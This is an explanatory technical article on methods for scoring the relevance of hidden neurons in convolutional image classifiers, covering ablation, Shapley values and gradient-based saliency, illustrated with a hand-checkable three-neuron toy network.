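# Scoring the relevance of neurons in image classifiers: occlusion, saliency maps, GradCAM, LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and DeepLIFT

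## What it means to score a neuron's relevance

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "labrador retriever". Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which consist of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the numbers in the layer below. Training sets the weights in these computations, so no programmer decides what a given neuron is for. Anyone who wants to know why the network chose a label therefore has to work it out afterwards.

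A relevance score is a number that estimates how much one neuron mattered to one label on one image. Six well-known methods produce such scores. Occlusion switches off pixels or neurons and measures the change in the output. Saliency maps use the derivative of the class score, and GradCAM averages that derivative over groups of neurons. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the neurons, working backwards from the output, and Deep Taylor Decomposition uses calculus to derive rules for that division. DeepLIFT compares the image with a neutral one. These methods are mostly known for their heatmaps over pixels, but each can also score every neuron inside the network, sometimes with a small extension.

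### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the layer's input. At each position, the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the input numbers beneath them, adds up the products and usually adds a constant, the bias. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, and a single neuron is one channel at one position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article about the classifier GoogLeNet, describes a layer as a cube with two axes for position and one for the channel. *Neuron Attribution*, a documentation page for Captum, a software library that computes relevance scores, gives the example of a layer with 12 channels on a 32 × 32 grid. That layer has 12,288 neurons, and the index (4, 1, 2) identifies one of them by channel, row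 and column.

After the weighted sum comes a nonlinear step, very often the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

ReLU keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, so activations in a ReLU network are never negative. The activations of one channel form its feature map. Pooling layers then shrink this map. Max pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest number in each small window.

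The final layer gives one number per class, the logit. A last function, softmax, turns the logits $y_1, y_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

Researchers who score neurons often explain the logit of the chosen class (the target logit) rather than its probability. One reason is that softmax squeezes the values, which *PCACE* (2021), a paper on ranking neurons, mentions in connection with a related technique. Another reason is that the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the logit of "dog" fell, so a score based on probability mixes evidence for one class with evidence against its rivals.

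A forward pass runs an image through the layers from bottom to top. Several of the six methods also need the gradient, the set of derivatives of the target logit. The derivative with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the logit would change if that activation changed slightly and the rest of its layer stayed fixed. A backward pass computes these derivatives for all neurons together, starting at the logit and applying the chain rule down through the layers. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) explain in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that a ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass sets the gradient that reaches it to zero, so no gradient passes through it to the layers below.

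### A score for one neuron, one image and one class

$R_j(x, c)$ denotes the relevance of neuron $j$ to class $c$ on image $x$. For a fixed trained network, its value depends on the image, the class, the neuron and the method. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) makes the dependence on the class explicit by giving each unit a list of scores for each input. The list has one entry if the score is the activation, and one entry per class if the score is a relevance from a variant of LRP, because LRP's backward computation starts from the output for a chosen class.

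Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced this variant in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, using the fact that a channel's relevance depends on the class. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, they took a channel that seems to encode "fur" and collected the images on which it was most relevant to the class "dog". The same channel can have a different collection for another class, which shows how the network uses fur for that class.

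A channel has many neurons, and people usually want one number for the whole channel. The common choice is to add up the scores over positions:

$$R_{\text{channel}}(x, c) = \sum_{j \in \text{channel}} R_j(x, c)$$

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, add up a channel's scores over all positions for their own score, conductance. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) do the same for theirs in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. A channel that scores +5 in one corner of the image and −5 in another then gets a total of zero, the same as a channel that never fired. Melander and colleagues therefore also add up the positive and negative parts separately. The sum also discards location, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls adding up over positions or over channels "extremely lossy". Without adding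 up, though, there are tens of thousands of separate neurons to look at, which is more than anyone can read.

### A network small enough to check by hand

There are no known correct relevance scores for the neurons in a real classifier. When a score looks wrong, the method may be at fault, or the network may be doing something odd. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) found no empirical test that could reliably tell these apart. A toy network avoids part of the problem because anyone can follow all of its arithmetic.

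Take three neurons in a hidden layer with activations $A = 3$, $B = 1$ and $C = 2$. Treat each as the only neuron in its channel, so that neuron scores and channel scores are the same thing. Above them sit two more neurons and the target logit $y$:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(A + B - C), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(1 - B - C), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| | On the image | With A, B and C at zero |
|---|---|---|
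| A, B, C | 3, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A + B − C | 2 | 0 |
| h1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 − B − C | −2 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 2 | −2 |

Two features of this network cause problems for scoring methods. First, C enters $h_1$ with a minus sign, so it offsets A and B. Second, B and C are redundant in $h_2$. This neuron lowers the logit $y$ whenever it is active, and it is active only when B + C is less than 1. On this image, B alone is just large enough to keep $h_2$ inactive, and C alone is more than large enough. Setting either one to zero therefore leaves $h_2$ at 0, while setting both to zero raises it to 1 and lowers the logit by 2.

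Here $h_2$ is saturated, so small changes to B or C have no effect on it, although a large enough change to both would. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network of the same form. Its two inputs both equal 1, and setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged. The gradient at that point is also zero, so a method based on small changes and a method that removes one input at a time both assign the inputs no relevance.

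Whether C helps or hurts depends on the starting point. For the image, raising C from 2 to 2.5 lowers $y$ from 2 to 1.5. But if all three neurons start at zero, switching on C alone raises $y$ from −2 to 0, because C silences $h_2$ while $h_1$ stays at zero. A method that gives C a single number has to weigh these two effects, and the network does not determine how.

### Firing, mattering, and the pixels behind a neuron

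A relevance score estimates how much a hidden neuron mattered to the output. It is easy to confuse with the neuron's activation, which is how strongly the neuron fired, and with a heatmap over the image showing which pixels made it fire. Such a heatmap need not involve any class.

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* uses "layer attribution" for the contribution of each neuron in a layer to the network's output. It uses "neuron attribution" for the contribution of each input feature to the activation of one hidden neuron. Someone who wants relevance scores for neurons and picks the functions with "neuron" in their names will therefore get arrays the size of the input image. Confusingly, the same page also lists raw activation as a simple form of layer attribution.

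Melander and colleagues borrow a clearer pair of terms from neuroscience: a unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. They call the combination of the two the unit's contribution. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise lists the causes of a component's activation and its downstream effects as separate problems. It also describes attribution to components as unsolved, and identifies a particular need for methods that go beyond first-order approximations, which treat the network as linear near the current image.

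A forward pass computes each neuron's activation, but activation alone can't show whether the neuron supports or opposes the prediction. In the toy network, C's activation is twice B's, but on this image a small increase in C lowers the logit, while a small increase in B raises it. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain more generally that ReLU activations are never negative, while a neuron's influence on the prediction can have either sign. Melander and colleagues describe the same problem in ResNet-50, a much larger classifier, where a highly active neuron can inhibit the output.

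Even ignoring signs, a neuron may activate strongly on something irrelevant to the class. Achtibat and colleagues found that the images that activate a channel most are not always those where the network uses it. The size of individual weights is also a poor guide to relevance. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* that the largest 10% of weights overlapped by at most about 25% with the weights whose removal changed accuracy most.

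### References and totals

Saying that something mattered means comparing it with a case where it was absent. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people make this comparison whenever they assign blame, and they build it into their definition of attribution, which takes both the actual image and a reference as inputs. Many papers call the reference a baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, treat the terms as synonyms and list black images, white images and the average of the two as common choices.

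There are two ways to choose reference activations for hidden neurons. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) runs a chosen reference input through the network and records every neuron's activation. Alternatively, one can set hidden activations to zero directly. The results can differ quite a bit, because biases may leave a hidden neuron active even on a black image. In the toy network, the reference is A = B = C = 0, where the logit is −2.

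Once there is a score for every neuron in a layer, it is natural to ask what the scores should add up to. Two answers are current. The older one in this literature comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and is known as conservation. The scores in every layer must have the same total, and that total is the output being explained:

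$$\sum_{j \in \text{layer } l} R_j(x, c) = y_c(x) \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

A positive score then means evidence for the class and a negative score evidence against it.

The other answer is completeness. Here the scores must add up to the difference between the output on the image $x$ and the output on the reference $x'$:

$$\sum_{j} R_j(x, c) = y_c(x) - y_c(x')$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this "summation-to-delta". If the image and the reference differ in a single feature, a method that satisfies completeness must assign that feature the entire difference in output. It therefore cannot give the feature a score of zero just because the network has saturated.

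In the toy network, conservation requires the scores of A, B and C to add up to 2, the logit on the image, while completeness requires them to add up to 2 − (−2) = 4. These totals differ by the logit at the reference, which comes from the constant 1 inside $h_2$. The totals are equal when the output at the reference is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a reference where it is close to zero, partly so that one can read the scores as shares of the output itself. The difference is therefore often small with real images, but it is worth checking before comparing scores from two methods.

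Neither requirement does much to determine an individual neuron's score. Bach and colleagues show this for conservation with a linear classifier whose output of 2 is the sum of two terms, 3 and −1. One rule divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of the terms and gives 1.5 and 0.5. Another gives each feature its own term, 3 and −1. Both pairs add up to 2, but the first gives a positive score to a feature that lowered the output. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give even cruder examples in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Spreading the output evenly over all pixels, or giving all of it to the first pixel, satisfies conservation exactly. Completeness can be met the same way, since 4, 0 and 0 would be a complete set of scores for A, B and C. Montavon and colleagues conclude that nobody can specify in advance every property that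 makes a set of scores meaningful, and that the remaining properties have to come from the choice of algorithm.

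## Occlusion: switching a neuron off

A direct way to find out whether something mattered is to remove it and see what changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this with parts of an image in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, to find out whether a classifier was locating the object in a photo or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photo, ran the network again at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network's prediction became "tennis ball". *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that uses random pixel values instead of grey.

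Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer. In a photo of a car, that map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photo, the most active map responded to people's faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on a dog. Covering pixels therefore shows which parts of the image the classifier needed, but finding out which feature maps it needed requires switching off the maps themselves.

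### The score for a hidden neuron

The hidden-layer version runs the image through the network, replaces neuron $j$'s activation $a_j$ with a fixed value $r_j$, and recomputes everything above it. The score is the resulting fall in the target logit:

$$R_j(x, c) = y_c(x) - y_c(x;\, a_j \leftarrow r_j)$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues compute this score for whole filters, replacing a channel's entire feature map at once, and call it the ablation score. It can differ from the sum of the scores of the channel's neurons. For example, if two neurons in one max-pooling window tie for the highest activation, removing either one leaves the maximum unchanged, so both score zero, but removing both may change the output a lot.

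In the toy network, replacing activations with zero gives these results:

| Ablated | h1 | h2 | y | Fall in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The scores are A = 2, B = 1 and C = −2. They add up to 1, although ablating all three neurons together lowers $y$ by 4.

### What to put in the neuron's place

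The replacement value is a choice, and different values answer different questions.

| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | What if the neuron had not fired? |
| Its mean activation over a dataset | What if it had fired as much as it does on average? |
| Its activation on a reference image | What if it had responded as it does to that image? |
| Its activation on other images, averaging the effects (resample ablation) | What if its response had been unrelated to this image? |
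| The constant that minimizes the network's loss (optimal ablation) | How well can the network do without information from this neuron? |

There are several ways to set a neuron's output to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues set a filter's bias to minus infinity, so that the sum is negative at every position and ReLU outputs zero. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) sets the weights and bias to zero instead. The two methods are equivalent in a plain ReLU layer, but they can differ if the layer uses batch normalization, which rescales the sums and adds a constant before the ReLU. That constant may keep the neuron active even when its weights are zero.

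The choice of replacement can change the sign of a score. Suppose that C is 0 on half of the other images in a dataset and 6 on the other half. Replacing C with zero gives it a score of −2 on the toy image. Mean ablation replaces C with its mean, 3, which lowers $y$ from 2 to 1 and gives a score of +1. Resample ablation tries 0 and 6 separately, gets −2 and +2, and averages them to 0. All three scores are correct, because they make different comparisons. C lowered the logit compared with not firing, but it also fired less than its average, which left the logit higher than it would otherwise have been. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, also notes that mean ablation averages the activations, whereas resample ablation averages the effects.

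Researchers have not settled which replacement is best for image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated growing numbers of feature maps in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos, and found that setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. One plausible reason is that ReLU neurons often output zero anyway, while a neuron that is usually inactive and occasionally very active may almost never be near its mean. But Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a few cases in fully connected networks where the mean was slightly less harmful. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, prefer the mean because it preserves the average signal that the layer passes on.

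Researchers who study language models now mostly reject zero as the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, since nothing makes zero a neutral state for a component, and lists the mean, resampling and optimal ablation as alternatives. (*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares all of these.) This objection is weaker for ReLU neurons, which output zero when they don't fire. However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset. A neuron that always outputs 5 would get a score of zero from either method, even if the next layer depends on that 5.

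Nearly all these replacements can create a combination of activations that no image would produce, because they change one neuron and leave the rest of its layer alone. The network's response to such a combination may tell us little about how it handles real images. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, makes this objection to zeroing and proposes changing the input instead, so that the chosen neurons' activations gradually fall to zero in the unmodified network. Every combination of activations along the way is then one that an input can produce. Other neurons change too, which suits Bleher's aim of finding groups of neurons that work together but makes the method less suitable for scoring a single neuron. So far Bleher has tried it only on tiny networks that sort points in a plane into quadrants.

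I would be wrong to treat ordinary ablation as useless on this account: it gives a correct answer about the function the network computes.

 The doubt is about how far that answer carries over to the images the network actually meets.

### Why the scores fall short

The toy scores add up to 1, but the joint effect is 4. Redundancy accounts for 2 of the missing 3, because either B or C alone is enough to keep $h_2$ at 0, so removing just one of them doesn't change $h_2$. The remaining 1 comes from an interaction in $h_1$. Without A, the sum B − C is −1, which ReLU raises to 0, so A gets a score of 2 although its activation adds 3 to the sum.

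Amjad and colleagues argue that most networks used in practice have far more neurons than they need, so ablating a single one often has a negligible effect. They prefer to ablate neurons cumulatively, which often does more damage than the single ablations added together.

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, distinguish how much a channel's activation reveals about the task from whether other channels in the same layer can replace it. An ablation score mixes the two. They estimate task information from the activation's correlation with the margin between the correct logit and the largest other logit. They estimate replaceability from how strongly the channel responds to variation in its input and how much it overlaps with other channels in the layer. In three classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between task information and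 response to input variation averaged only about 0.01. The replaceability measures better predicted which channels the network could lose, although weight size was still the best single score in one of the three, VGG-16. A channel can therefore carry a lot of information about the class and still have a low ablation score, because other channels can replace it.

### Averaging over orders of removal

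If B's score depends on whether C is still present, one remedy is to remove the neurons one at a time, in every possible order, and average the drop in $y$ caused by removing each neuron. Each row below shows these drops for one order.

| Order of removal | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
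| C, A, B | 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| **Average** | **7/3** | **11/6** | **−1/6** | **4** |

These averages are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For $n$ neurons the formula is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ V(S_\pi \cup \{j\}) - V(S_\pi) \big]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders of removal, $S_\pi$ is the set of neurons still active after $j$ has gone, and $V$ is the output with only the listed neurons active. Every row adds up to 4, so the averages do too, which makes the scores complete.

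Many other divisions would also satisfy completeness. Ghorbani and Zou list the further properties that single out this one: a neuron that never makes a difference gets zero, two interchangeable neurons get equal scores, and if the output is a sum of two parts, so are the scores. By the last property, C's score is the sum of its scores through $h_1$ and $h_2$. Through $h_2$, B and C score 1 each because they contribute equally to keeping it inactive. Through $h_1$, C scores −7/6. C's total is therefore −1/6, as small as an unimportant neuron's score might be, because it averages effects that range from −2 to +2 depending on which other neurons are active.

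Shapley values also strengthen the objection about unnatural activations, because many of the sets they average over have most of the network switched off.

### One image or a whole dataset

So far the output has been a logit on one image. Many ablation studies instead measure the loss of accuracy over thousands of images, which can give a different result. Suppose that in the toy example the highest logit among the other classes is 0.5. Ablating B halves the target logit to 1, but the label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Ablating A lowers the target logit to 0 and changes the label. Ablating a neuron that is decisive on a few images but irrelevant on the rest will also hardly change average accuracy.

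Morcos and colleagues ran an influential study of this second kind in 2018. They asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network needs. Their selectivity index compares a unit's mean activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{max}$, with its mean on all the others, $\mu_{-max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero, treating each feature map in convolutional networks as one unit, and measured the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity barely correlated with the damage (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and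 suggested that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading.

Zhou and colleagues replied with the same kind of experiment but looked at each class separately. They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognize 365 kinds of places. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50%. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. With 200 test images per class, a drop of 23% means about 46 images, which is hard to attribute to chance even though picking the worst of 365 classes favours large drops. The affected classes also made sense given what the units responded to.

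The two results are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say, because selective units mattered to particular classes and averaging over all classes hid this. The strength of the link is less clear. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review co-written by two researchers from the original study, reports that switching off more selective units did cause larger drops in accuracy for the worst-hit class, but the correlation was only about 0.22 in size. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units were important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

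Amjad and colleagues found another reason for the negative result. Selectivity tends to rise with depth, while Morcos and colleagues had found that ablating neurons in early layers does more damage. Pooling neurons from all layers can therefore hide or reverse a relationship that exists within each layer. In Amjad and colleagues' ReLU networks, ablating the more selective neurons in a single layer did more damage than ablating the less selective ones.

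*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablating units in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating class-selective neurons does more harm in the first epochs (passes through the training data) than later. A neuron's importance, as measured by ablation, therefore depends on when in training it is ablated.

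Removing a few filters can be enough to change the label a classifier gives an image. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from a GoogLeNet classifier in order of their conductance. On average, removing only 3.7 of the 5,484 filters changed the prediction, and the most needed for any of the 100 images was 16.

### Shapley values in real networks

Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values for all 17,216 filters that precede the logits in Inception-v3, a large image classifier. They used accuracy on batches of images as $V$ and replaced each ablated filter's output with its mean. Trying every order is impossible, so they sampled orders at random, stopped each run once accuracy had collapsed, and took further samples only for filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain.

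Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters changed nothing. The drops are much larger than the effects of single units in AlexNet, probably in large part because the filters were removed together. The test favours Shapley values because it checks them by removing filters, which is also how they are calculated. Using means may also have increased the damage, given what Morcos and colleagues found, but removing random filters in the same way did no harm.

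The same method works with other choices of $V$. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on a single class and excluded the filters most important overall. Removing 40 of the remaining filters severely damaged recognition of classes such as "zebra", while overall accuracy remained largely intact. One of the critical filters for "dumbbell" responded to people with bare arms, presumably because they often appear in photos of dumbbells. In a network that classified faces by gender, they looked for filters with negative values on a demographically balanced test set. Zeroing those filters raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining.

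Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended the approach under the name multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis. They let $V$ be any output, including a whole image, so a unit's score can be a map with one number per output pixel. To study how training affects the distribution of contributions across neurons, they trained networks with 200 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, with and without regularization (a penalty on large weights), repeating each set-up ten times. They then zeroed the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values. Accuracy fell to chance in the regularized networks, but only to 50% in the others. Removing the other 160 neurons did not harm the regularized networks and slightly hurt the unregularized ones. Regularization had apparently concentrated the contributions in a few neurons, so whether a classifier has a small set of critical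 neurons depends partly on its training.

Shapley values have since been put to practical use. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026), for example, uses them to rank neurons and decide which to select when capacity is limited. Estimating Shapley values still takes a lot of computation, because each sampled order requires many runs of the network. They also give only one number per neuron. Dixit and colleagues point out that overlap between two neurons is invisible in their individual scores, and that finding it requires analyzing pairs. In the toy network, you can't tell from the values 11/6 and −1/6 that B and C back each other up.

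## Saliency maps: the gradient of the class score

Measuring ablation scores for a whole layer takes one run of the network per neuron, while a single backward pass gives the derivative of the target logit with respect to every neuron. But a derivative describes only the effect of small changes, and switching a neuron off is usually a large change.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this derivative to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They started from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

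$$y_c(x) \approx y_c(x_0) + \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i}), \qquad w_i = \left.\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0}$$

The saliency of pixel $i$ is the absolute value $|w_i|$. A colour pixel has three such values, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. The most salient pixels are those where a small change affects the score most, and we can expect them to lie on the object.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tests how well saliency maps locate objects by turning the maps into bounding boxes. In a contest for locating objects in photos, these boxes had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained only on labels, without the positions of objects. But the boxes also relied on a separate algorithm, which used colour to extend the salient patches to the rest of the object.

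### Stopping at a hidden layer

The backward pass goes through every hidden layer on its way to the pixels. To score hidden neurons, one stops it at their layer and reads off the derivatives:

$$R_j(x, c) = \left|\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

Simonyan and colleagues write out the backward step for each kind of layer. A convolution layer convolves the incoming gradient with the flipped filter. An inactive ReLU blocks the gradient. Max pooling sends the gradient to the position that had the largest activation in its window. So if a layer feeds only into max pooling over non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows, at least three quarters of its neurons get a score of zero.

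In the toy network, $h_1$ is active and lets a gradient of 1 through, while $h_2$ is inactive and blocks its gradient of −2. The gradients for A, B and C are therefore 1, 1 and −1. Their absolute values are all 1, so saliency ranks the three neurons equally, whereas ablation gave them scores of 2, 1 and −2.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Taking the absolute value of the gradient removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it. For this reason, *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) leaves saliency maps out of its comparison.

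There is a case for discarding the sign of a pixel's gradient. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a ball, which may be dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one. Brightening its pixels lowers the score for "ball" in the first photo and raises it in the second, although the ball matters equally in both. They got clearer maps by taking absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that gradient methods did better with absolute values. I don't think this applies to hidden neurons. A neuron's activation measures how strongly its pattern is present, so the sign of its gradient shows whether more of that pattern would raise or lower the class score.

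Even with its sign, the gradient measures only sensitivity, the logit's rate of change. To estimate the neuron's contribution to the present logit, one multiplies the gradient by the activation:

$$R_j(x, c) = a_j \, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_j}$$

The pixel version is usually called gradient × input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside et al., 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For hidden neurons, it therefore approximates the ablation score with little compute.

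| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Absolute gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × activation | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Fall in y when ablated | 2 | 1 | −2 |

The approximation is exact for B and C but too high for A, because it is linear and does not include the floor at zero in $h_1$.

Ancona and colleagues explain the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments. One returns 1.05 times the money put in and the other returns 10 times. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second. But with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes more to the final capital, $105,000 compared with $10,000. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) makes the same distinction for a car detector. Gradients can be used to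 answer "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than "what makes this image a car?"

They also show that gradient × input satisfies conservation exactly in ReLU networks without biases. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so the products of gradient and input add up to the output. The toy network has a bias, the 1 inside $h_2$, but $h_2$ is inactive on this image, so the scores 3, 1 and −2 still add up to the logit, 2.

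Gradient × activation is also better than the gradient alone for comparing hidden neurons, because it doesn't depend on how each neuron is scaled. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but the neuron's activation doubles and its gradient halves. Its saliency therefore halves even though its effect on the output is the same, while gradient × activation is unchanged. This is rarely a problem for pixels because they all share one scale.

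Some objections to gradient × input apply mainly to pixels. Smilkov and colleagues point out that it can never highlight a black ball if black is encoded as 0. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks for handwritten digits that gave the same outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical, but gradient × input gave different heatmaps. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes the multiplication as a filter that doesn't depend on the model, so some of a heatmap's sharpness may come from the photo itself. For a hidden ReLU neuron, by contrast, zero means that the neuron did not fire, and the network itself computes the activation.

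One objection does apply to hidden neurons, which is that the product is always zero for a neuron that didn't fire, even if its inactivity mattered. In the toy network, $h_2$ has a product of zero, but the logit would fall by 2 if $h_2$ rose to 1, as the plain gradient of −2 shows. So both the product and the gradient are worth checking, particularly for neurons that don't fire on the image.

### Saturation and overshoot

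Two tiny networks show how badly gradient × activation can fail. Each has a single hidden neuron with activation $a$, so any sensible contribution score should attribute the whole change in output to that neuron.

| Output | a | Value of output | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Fall when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(a, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| max(a − 1, 0) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

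In the first network, the output rises with $a$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At $a = 2$ the neuron has produced the whole output, but the gradient is zero, so multiplying it by the activation also gives zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show that gradients can be zero for an input that changed the prediction. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) evaluates it at x = 2 and finds that gradient × input is zero too.

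In the second network, the neuron has only just passed the threshold of 1. The gradient is already 1, so the product is 1.1, eleven times the output. The linear estimate extends the slope down to $a = 0$, although the output is flat below the threshold. The 2017 paper on DeepLIFT by Shrikumar and colleagues gives a more extreme example, a ReLU with a bias of −10. As its input passes 10, the product jumps from 0 to just over 10, while the output is still close to 0.

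Both examples correct misprints in the paper by Dhamdhere and colleagues. Their saturation example has max where it needs min, so the output is not flat at 2. Their overshoot example uses an input slightly below 1, where the gradient is 0 and the product is correct.

Saturation also happens in large networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random photos from black to their normal intensity while tracking GoogLeNet's output for the top class. The output levelled off for every photo, and for most of them at only about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the activations in intermediate layers levelled off too, so the cause isn't only that softmax can't exceed 1. They hypothesize that the gradients of important features become small only after the network has learned those features well, which would make gradients least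 informative about the features it has learned best.

One of their photos showed a reflex camera, which the network recognized with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with high gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. This is good evidence that the gradient didn't measure contribution. It may still have measured sensitivity to small changes correctly, because blacking out a region is a large change.

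A common remedy is to average the gradient along a path from a reference image to the input image, so that the average includes both the steep and flat parts of the curve.

### Why gradients are noisy

Saliency maps often look speckled, with bright pixels scattered far from the object. Smilkov and colleagues found that this is likely because the derivatives fluctuate strongly even when the image barely changes. They saw this in the derivatives for a single pixel when they changed a photo by too little for anyone to notice, although the network classified the photo correctly throughout.

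This can happen because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Suppose that in the toy network A is 3, B is 0.50 and C is 0.51. The gradients of B and C are 1 and −1. Lowering both activations by 0.01 brings their sum below 1 and switches $h_2$ on. The gradients are now 3 and 1, so C now supports the class instead of opposing it, although the logit has hardly changed.

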